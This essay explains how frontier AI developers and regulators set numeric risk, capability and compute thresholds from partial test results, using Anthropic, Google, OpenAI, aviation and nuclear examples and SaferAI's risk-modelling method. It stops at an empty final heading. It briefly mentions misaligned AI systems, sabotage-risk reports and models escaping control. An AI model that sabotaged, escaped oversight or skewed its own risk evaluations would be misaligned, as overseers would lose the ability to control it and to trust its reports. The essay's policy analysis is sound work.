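# Setting numeric risk and capability thresholds for AI models from early and partial test results

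## What a threshold is and why it is set before the evidence is complete

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, written down in advance, that requires a response when an AI model reaches it. The response might be tighter security, restrictions on users, a delay or a legal duty to report. Companies that build the most capable models set thresholds, and so do some of the governments that regulate them. Whoever applies a threshold has to judge the model by the test results available at the time.

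Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, faced such a comparison in November 2026. Its policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that on November 9 the company judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold but called that judgement uncertain, and that on November 10 it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

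Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But METR's estimate could not have settled the matter. The estimate of 1.9 is below 2, but its interval extends well above 2, so nobody could use it to rule the threshold out, which means showing at a stated confidence that a model is below the threshold. The baselines also differ, because METR compared progress with the pace before October 2025, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at double the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI.

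### Risk, capability and compute

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, tell thresholds apart by the quantity that each one limits.

A *risk threshold* limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a threshold might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in other fields use limits of this kind, such as American aviation's one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk threshold directly limits what people care about, but somebody has to estimate the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains that this is hard for AI because there is little accident history to count and models may fail in ways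 nobody has seen before.

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This definition doesn't include the probability of harm. Capability thresholds also leave out other factors that affect harm, such as how many people want to cause it, whether they can access the model and how well society has prepared. But testers can assess a model's ability far more easily than the risk it creates, so Koessler and colleagues make capability the main trigger for extra safeguards.

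A *compute threshold* limits the number of computing operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls into a class with heavier duties. Developers can forecast this number early, which is its main appeal, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a small model with harmful abilities can fall below the threshold, while large harmless models take up evaluators' time. Koessler and colleagues want compute used only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a model can be released.

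Capability serves as a proxy for risk, and compute as a proxy for capability. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and compute is easier still, but compute is also less relevant to risk than capability is.

Some developers use thresholds that don't fit neatly into this scheme. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses what the Frontier Model Forum calls outcome-based thresholds. It lists outcomes it considers intolerable, describes the scenarios that would lead to them, and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This is close to a capability threshold, but it includes the reasoning about harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called the lines in its 2023 framework "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues count them as capability thresholds because they described abilities and gave no likelihood or severity of harm.

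### From a tolerated risk to a decision

A capability threshold is described in words, so a developer needs two things to relate it to a numeric test result. An *indicator* is a measurable quantity, such as a test score, that serves as evidence of the capability. A *cut-off score* is the value of the indicator that triggers a decision. The developer may also set an *alert threshold*, a cut-off placed below the capability threshold to leave time to act before a model reaches the capability threshold. The distance between the two thresholds is the *safety margin*.

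Koessler and colleagues give a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon as an example of what a company might accept when it releases a model. The example here uses that figure as the tolerated risk, and the other details are invented. Analysts build a risk model, a chain of steps from the model's ability to the harm with a probability or quantity at each step. They conclude that risk would exceed the limit once a model could guide a biology graduate through work that now takes a specialist, so that ability becomes the capability threshold. Because nobody can test it on a real weapon, the developer uses the share of laboratory troubleshooting questions that the model answers correctly as its indicator. Biologists judge that a model with the dangerous ability would get at least 80% right, so the developer sets the cut-off score at 80% and an alert threshold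 at 65%. A score of 68% would then trigger closer testing and work on safeguards, while a model that scored 82% would stay unreleased until the safeguards were in place.

Every step in this chain is a judgement, and a mistake in one carries unnoticed into the next. If the biologists are wrong about the 80% figure, a precise test score does not correct the error.

A company could estimate the risk from a model and compare it directly with the risk threshold, as companies in other industries commonly do. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on this for now because AI risk estimates are too unreliable. They would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those. They also observed in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they were willing to accept. Without such limits, it was unclear whether the companies'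 capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

The choice of indicator can matter more than the exact cut-off. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic would by then have far exceeded a threshold of doubled productivity, but whether it had reached one of doubled progress was still in dispute. Anthropic chose progress as its indicator, and notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its rate. In its worked example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×.

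### Why the line comes first

The most practical reason to set a threshold early is that safeguards take time to build. The Frontier Model Forum says that defences against weapons and advanced cyber risks may need long preparation before a model's release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, moved more than 100 additional employees onto safety projects and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay. A developer that starts this kind of work only after a positive test result will have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready.

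A model's capabilities can also change between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic set its comprehensive assessments at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or every six months of accumulated improvements after training. Any gains within such an interval go unmeasured. At the time, the company judged this danger minimal because capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected that firmer predictions might become necessary, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). But in a November 2026 filing it acknowledged that it had not always promptly recognised a significant acceleration in its own model development and might fail to do so again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

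Setting a threshold early also makes it harder for a developer to adjust the limit to suit the result. By the time a result arrives, the developer has paid for the training run and probably has a release date. If the model scores 68%, the developer can easily find reasons why the limit should be 70%. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that criteria fixed in advance guard against this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), applies the same idea by requiring developers that sign it to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached.

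Setting a threshold early does not entirely remove the temptation. Companies may skew the measurement instead, and Koessler and colleagues concede that a risk threshold gives them a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A company can also reword a threshold that it wrote itself. Anthropic revised its research-automation threshold in July 2026, saying that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company declared the revised threshold met four months later, which suggests that the revision was not meant to evade it.

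The serious argument against setting limits early is that people know least at that point. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024 because such tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and its current policy does not say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a fair objection to fixing a particular test years ahead, but it is much weaker against fixing the tolerated harm, because the number of deaths a society will accept does not go out of date when a better benchmark appears. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds partly because they avoid locking in premature safety measures. By that reasoning, the tolerated harm is the part to settle early, yet companies had left it blank.

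### How the results fall short

Often there are too few observations. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 ranges from progress speeding up by half to nearly tripling, and a model's score on a test it has taken only a few times is similarly uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

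The model tested may not be the one people end up using. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff assess checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model taken during development, to look for material changes in capability. They may run lighter versions of the main tests on these checkpoints. Further training can add abilities that the snapshot lacked. Anthropic went further and based its November declaration on models it expected to build.

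The tasks are also stand-ins for the dangerous ability. METR reports that, to judge whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help with biological weapons, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. A model that does well on all of these is more likely to have the dangerous ability, but it could still be little use to someone in a real laboratory.

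Testers also run short of time and tools. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called *elicitation*. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step before answering. It thought there was little risk that the results substantially understated the model's abilities. It also lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Google says that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do.

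These gaps matter most when a model is close to a threshold, since a crude test is enough when it is far below. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like. Despite that conclusion, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

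### Origins and the levels now in use

Safety frameworks set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. It defined levels of capability and paired them with required protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

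The practice spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, while governments declared a similar aim in a ministerial statement. Koessler and colleagues quote a passage that lets companies base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds.

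The three best-known frameworks name their levels differently. Anthropic's July 2026 version keeps the term ASL only for protections already in place, such as ASL-3, and describes future danger through a table of capability thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpted in December 2025, has two levels. A model at *High* could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release, while a model at *Critical* poses a meaningful risk of creating an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards while still in development. Google's April 2026 version calls its main thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.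 Google has also added lower *Tracked Capability Levels* for significant but not severe harm. None of these definitions includes a numeric probability of harm.

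## How much risk is too much

A numeric limit on risk needs a severity, a period and a probability. For example, a limit might require the chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year (the figures are invented). If the limit didn't specify a period, a company could meet it by measuring the risk per week instead of per year. The words "at least" ensure that the limit also covers an accident that kills a million people.

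AI developers rarely state their risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, reviewed twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found none that did. Some American statutes now specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage, but no probability. Risk managers in other fields work in a different order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk.

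### Where aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

The American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour covers failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. It applies to each type of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators derived the figure from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and gave each an equal share:

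10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight-hour

The British nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite came instead from comparisons with risks that people already lived with. They apply to the yearly chance that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given person living nearby. A chance above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out both figures in 1988, after a public inquiry into a new reactor. The higher figure was about the average person's yearly chance of dying in a road accident. The lower one was small enough that people do not normally change their behaviour because of it.

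Between the two limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Meeting a particular risk number does not end this duty. For example, if a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death each year, a better cooling system that halved the risk would prevent four deaths on average over forty years. The benefit would be £8 million if the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million. The operator would still have to build the system if it cost £12 million, because the rule is deliberately weighted towards safety, but could refuse if it cost £400 million.

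AI regulators could not simply copy these figures. A nuclear plant endangers mainly the people around it, while AI models have users almost everywhere. If each of eight billion people faced a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000, about 8,000 would die each year if the deaths occurred independently. But a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000,000 that everyone dies at once would give each person the same risk. Few people would find the two equally tolerable, so a limit for AI has to account for how many people might die at once as well as the risk to each person.

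### The case for a number and the case against

Koessler and colleagues favour numeric risk thresholds partly because such thresholds limit harm itself, but AI's short accident history makes it hard to tell whether a company has met one. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held a workshop at the AI Action Summit in 2025 where people disagreed about this. According to the OECD's account, some participants doubted that AI could adopt the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power, because AI systems are novel, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also novel when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

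The nuclear precedent supports setting a limit early, but it gives little reason to trust an AI company's claim to have met it. Reactor engineers had few accidents to study, but they could measure how often pumps and valves failed and combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction from AI. The forecaster has no similar past events to point to, unlike insurers, who have records of accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has a theory of AI progress and its governance comparable to the physics of impacts, which astronomers can use with data on thousands of small asteroid strikes to estimate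 the chance of a giant one.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's estimates of rare events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

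The forecasts differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500 a year. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 lies between them, so under that rule the risk would be intolerable by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'. But both are far above 1 in 1,000,000, so the rule would require developers to keep reducing the risk whichever group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this use of the numbers, since they regard them as guesses, but it shows that some decisions would be the same even if forecasters disagreed greatly.

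Their objection is limited to extinction risk and to governments, which owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. Other harms are better documented than extinction. Cybercrime, for instance, has known victims and losses, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate AI's contribution to it that allows comparison with risk thresholds and with better-studied risks in other sectors. This is a reasonable answer for cybercrime, but it does not help much with the loss of control over AI systems, where the objection still stands. A society could still choose a limit for that risk, though it would struggle to apply it.

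Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds so that companies allocate safety work consistently. If a given sum would prevent two expected deaths from cyberattacks or twenty from biological weapons, a common measure shows where to spend it. But developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so they cannot add up all its risks. A company that followed its numbers closely might spend too much on the dangers that are easiest to count. The workshop's participants warned against holding every domain to the same standard when the evidence differs so much, since cybercrime is an established problem and AI systems acting autonomously are a newer one. They also thought that numbers can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. Separate limits for separate harms would meet part of this objection but lose some of the consistency that made numbers attractive.

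Fixing a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning, but companies are still tempted to estimate low, most of all when the limit is strict and the estimate is uncertain. If the limit is 0.01% and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a company could easily arrive at 0.009%. The best defence is to have the company publish its calculations. To lower an estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, it must then claim that some step in the chain of events leading to harm is ten times less likely, and outsiders can dispute that claim. They have much less to dispute when a company merely calls the risk acceptable.

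### Risk compared with what

Many harms that AI might cause would also happen without it. Criminals already break into computer networks, so the total chance of a damaging cyberattack might exceed a set limit before anyone released a new model. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise means far more deaths for heart attacks than for shark attacks.

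Developers already consider how much risk a model adds beyond existing tools when they decide which dangers belong in their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than a similarly effective substitute for those tools. Added risk also matters in the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It also acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

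A developer can choose from several baselines, and the choice can decide the result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that with the second baseline, each new model can seem to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

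*marginal risk is bs*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% in a month, for a total increase of about 10%. A limit on the risk that each release adds can allow this. Suppose that every release carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, and that a regulator approves any release that adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. The first release brings the total to 1%, the second to 1.99% and the tenth to 9.6%. If all ten companies release a model every month for a year, the total reaches 70%, although every release was within the limit. Limiting total risk to two percentage points above that of a world without AI would have stopped the third release.

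One commenter on the post pointed out that the companies' risks might overlap. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system that could kill everyone. The first one built decides the outcome, and has only a 10% chance of being sufficiently aligned, meaning that it would not actually kill everyone. The chance of disaster with three developers, and then with two, is:

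(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

(1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.40%

The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. The post's author agreed that the original analysis had been too naive for large risks like these, though more accurate for small ones. But the commenter's example makes marginal limits look even worse, because the three developers are identical and each adds 2.88 points to the risk from the other two. All three would pass a limit of three points, even though the total chance of disaster is 89%.

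As *marginal risk is bs* points out, a company can also pass a marginal test by splitting a large increase in risk across several releases, without slowing its overall pace. Limiting the increase per year would close this loophole for a single company, but would not stop ten companies from each using their full allowance.

Other industries also compare risks, but usually in a way that keeps the total from growing. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When a new railway system replaces an old one under this rule, passengers are at least as safe as before. But a new AI model often joins the ones already in use, so its risk can add to theirs. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor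 had caused more deaths.

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's version allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Meta's test is whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which implicitly compares it with other models. Read literally, the test could clear two equally dangerous models because neither is unique.

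The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little when a malicious user can use another company's model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if malicious users know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining it with others. Even then, the argument would apply only to deliberate misuse. Harmful health advice, for instance, reaches more people when a second company drops its safeguards. A company relying on such a clause also has to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, when it often struggles to assess its own.

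A fixed baseline would solve much of this, but a developer cannot control the total risk alone, because it also depends on what others release. Koessler and colleagues also warn that counting the models competitors are expected to release could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

### What Google accepts

Under its April 2026 framework, Google deems the risk acceptable if a model has reached none of the framework's capability thresholds. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". It considers how effective the safeguards are, how widely it will deploy the model, how frequent and severe related harms have been, and what other public models can do. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

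Williams and colleagues report that Google's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision for adjusting security when comparable public models had weaker protection. In the April 2026 version, the comparison can affect both security and the safeguards on a model's use. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise in its acceptance test to keep the safeguards on use stricter than a competitor's. In the ten-developer case, each company could satisfy this part of the test by citing the other nine.

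For models that could automate AI research, Google's list of considerations for deployment safeguards includes the model's own tendencies instead of competitors' models. This is sensible, because another company's uncontrollable model does not make Google's any less dangerous. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second could double the chance of an escape. Google still compares security measures with those of similar models.

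Google's test contains no probability or number of deaths. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The British nuclear rule also takes costs into account, but it requires a safety measure unless the cost is *grossly* disproportionate. Google does not say how much weight it gives to safety, so outsiders cannot work out which risks it would refuse to take.

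### Who should choose the limit

The OECD put such questions to specialists and the public in 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports both exercises. The researchers invited 379 experts to take the survey, 268 from the OECD's own network and 111 from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October, 166 of them rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

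| Statement | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

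The experts were much less sure that thresholds should be numeric. When asked whether thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. Private-sector respondents were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, with a mean score of −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Companies write most capability thresholds, so this reluctance may help explain why so few of them have stated how much risk they would tolerate.

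The public consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and asked six open questions on the OECD's website. Only 45 people took part, and they were self-selected, so their answers do not represent public opinion. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Twelve stressed using expert assessment to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation.

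Both exercises are better evidence about who should set thresholds than about whether to have them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never explicitly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and may have implied that they were. Some participants still questioned this. The experts also did not agree on how to justify a particular limit.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes more specific proposals from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for "intolerable risk" thresholds. The term echoes the companies' promises at the Seoul summit. The proposals cover eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. The researchers want margins of safety to allow for uncertainty,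 and they want many groups to deliberate on where the thresholds should lie.

Newman and colleagues would have governments, universities and civil society help choose thresholds as well as check them. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers do not have the final say on whether their own products are safe. They doubt that industry initiatives can fill this role, because the leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

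Their list is much broader than those of most developers, and its categories call for different kinds of limit. Discrimination already happens often enough to measure, so a threshold could limit how frequently a model treats people unfairly. A biological attack made possible by AI might never have happened before, so a threshold for it has to rely on an estimated probability. Better data would help with both, but people would still have to decide how many deaths or how much unfair treatment is intolerable.

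## From a tolerated risk to a capability level

After someone sets a limit on risk, the developer has to work out how capable an AI model can become before it exceeds that limit. Analysts do this by building a risk model that traces how what attackers can do leads to harm. They then work backwards through it from the harm that society will tolerate to the level of capability that would cause it.

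An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that twenty groups try to release a dangerous pathogen each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. A regulator decides that a new AI model may add no more than 0.01 to this number. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, so an uplift of 2 would double each group's chance. If the uplift is U, the added risk is

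20 × 0.001 × (U − 1)

which stays within the limit as long as U is no more than

1 + 0.01 ÷ (20 × 0.001) = 1.5

The capability threshold is therefore the ability to raise a group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%.

Nobody would know the 0.1% figure that precisely. The same calculation gives a permitted uplift of about 2.7 if the true chance is 0.03%, but only about 1.17 if it is 0.3%. A model that doubled every group's chances would be acceptable in the first case, but in the second it would add six times the tolerated risk. The permitted uplift falls as the baseline rises because the regulator set the limit in absolute terms.

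Better information about the other inputs barely helps. If analysts knew only that there were between 18 and 22 groups, the permitted uplift would range from 1.56 to 1.45, which hardly matters next to a range from 2.7 to 1.17. When inputs are multiplied together and their errors are independent, the largest error dominates. Suppose one input is uncertain by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 1.1. Their product is then uncertain by a factor of

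exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 1.1)²) ≈ 3.01

Eliminating the smaller error would only reduce this to 3, because the threshold is at least as uncertain as its least certain input.

The model might also attract new attackers. If five more groups tried because AI made the work look easier, the permitted uplift would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. With ten more groups it would fall to 1, and the added attempts would use up the whole allowance even if the model made no group better at the task. A threshold based only on how much the model helps each attacker would leave out the risk from these added attempts.

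### Building the model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes six steps for building such models. SaferAI's researchers tried the method on cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, since they cannot model every attack. They describe each scenario as a combination of an attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI listed options for each, which gave about 560 combinations, and kept nine after dropping those that were implausible, rare or nearly identical to others. In one of the nine, criminals break into a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom.

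The second step is to split each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because attackers must complete every step of an attack. In an invented example, if they have a 50% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of gaining administrator rights, a 25% chance of installing their software and an 80% chance of extracting the data, they succeed in 5% of their attempts. If they can try alternative routes, only one has to work, so two independent routes with a 30% chance each give them a 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% chance of success.

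Risk modellers have to judge how finely to split an attack into steps. Experts find narrow questions easier, and a detailed model shows which steps hold attackers back. But that model leaves out any route nobody thought to list, whereas an expert who estimates the whole attack may implicitly allow for such routes. Experts who answer many narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, and their combined answers then don't describe any of those attacks.

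The analysts then estimate the baseline, the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI. SaferAI used incident reports and statistics from government agencies, police and security companies, and had a specialist review each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person. Expert review also could not fill the gaps in the data. Murray and colleagues found little information on how often each step of an attack succeeds, because criminals do not publish their failures and companies often conceal attacks. In the pathogen example, the chance of success was also the input that changed the threshold most.

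In the fourth step, the analysts choose indicators of what a model can do. SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. It wanted realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty and that the best models had not yet mastered. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, although several of the scenarios depend on deception.

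Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored about 20% on Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% later that year. Once a model can solve every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a more dangerous one, and the experts' estimates only go up to a level of ability that models have already passed.

The next step connects test results to harm. SaferAI shows experts a benchmark task and asks them to assume that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely criminals with full access to that model are to complete a given part of the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually.

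This takes a lot of work. The small-company ransomware scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give fifty sets of figures. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part, which was enough to cover only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. The researchers also saved effort by not asking about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Even a perfect model could raise the success rate of such a step by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18.

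Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and calculates the yearly harm. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution. Each run uses only one expert's ranges because some experts are more pessimistic than others about everything. If the computer mixed their answers within a run, high and low values would tend to cancel out, and the estimate of yearly harm would look more certain than it is.

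### Running it backwards

These six steps produce an estimate of yearly harm for each capability level. The capability threshold is the lowest level at which the estimate exceeds the limit.

First, though, the limit has to apply to the same thing as the model. A regulator would probably set one limit for all ransomware, not for ransomware attacks on small companies through flaws in public-facing software. SaferAI's procedure is to work out how the scenario relates to the broader category, scale the limit to match, calculate how strong the safeguards must be to stay below it, and then measure whether they are. Suppose that a regulator tolerates $10 billion a year of added ransomware damage and that the scenario accounts for a tenth of the category. Its share of the limit is $1 billion. If the risk model predicts $4 billion of added damage, the safeguards must prevent three-quarters of it.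 (All these figures are invented.)

The one-tenth share is also an estimate, and AI could change it by making some kinds of attack easier than others. SaferAI acknowledges that it had to make its scenarios so detailed that their risks do not add up to the total risk. A developer could therefore stay within the limit in all nine scenarios and still exceed it through an attack that nobody had modelled.

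The permitted uplift in the pathogen example also has to be translated into a model capability. If AI helps with only one step of an attack, the permitted uplift for the whole attack applies to that step. A limit of 1.5 would let the chance of success at a step rise from 25% to 37.5%. If attackers already completed the step 80% of the time, no model could exceed the limit there, because even certain success would be an uplift of only 1.25. The threshold should therefore be set for the steps where attackers most often fail.

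### What the experts answered

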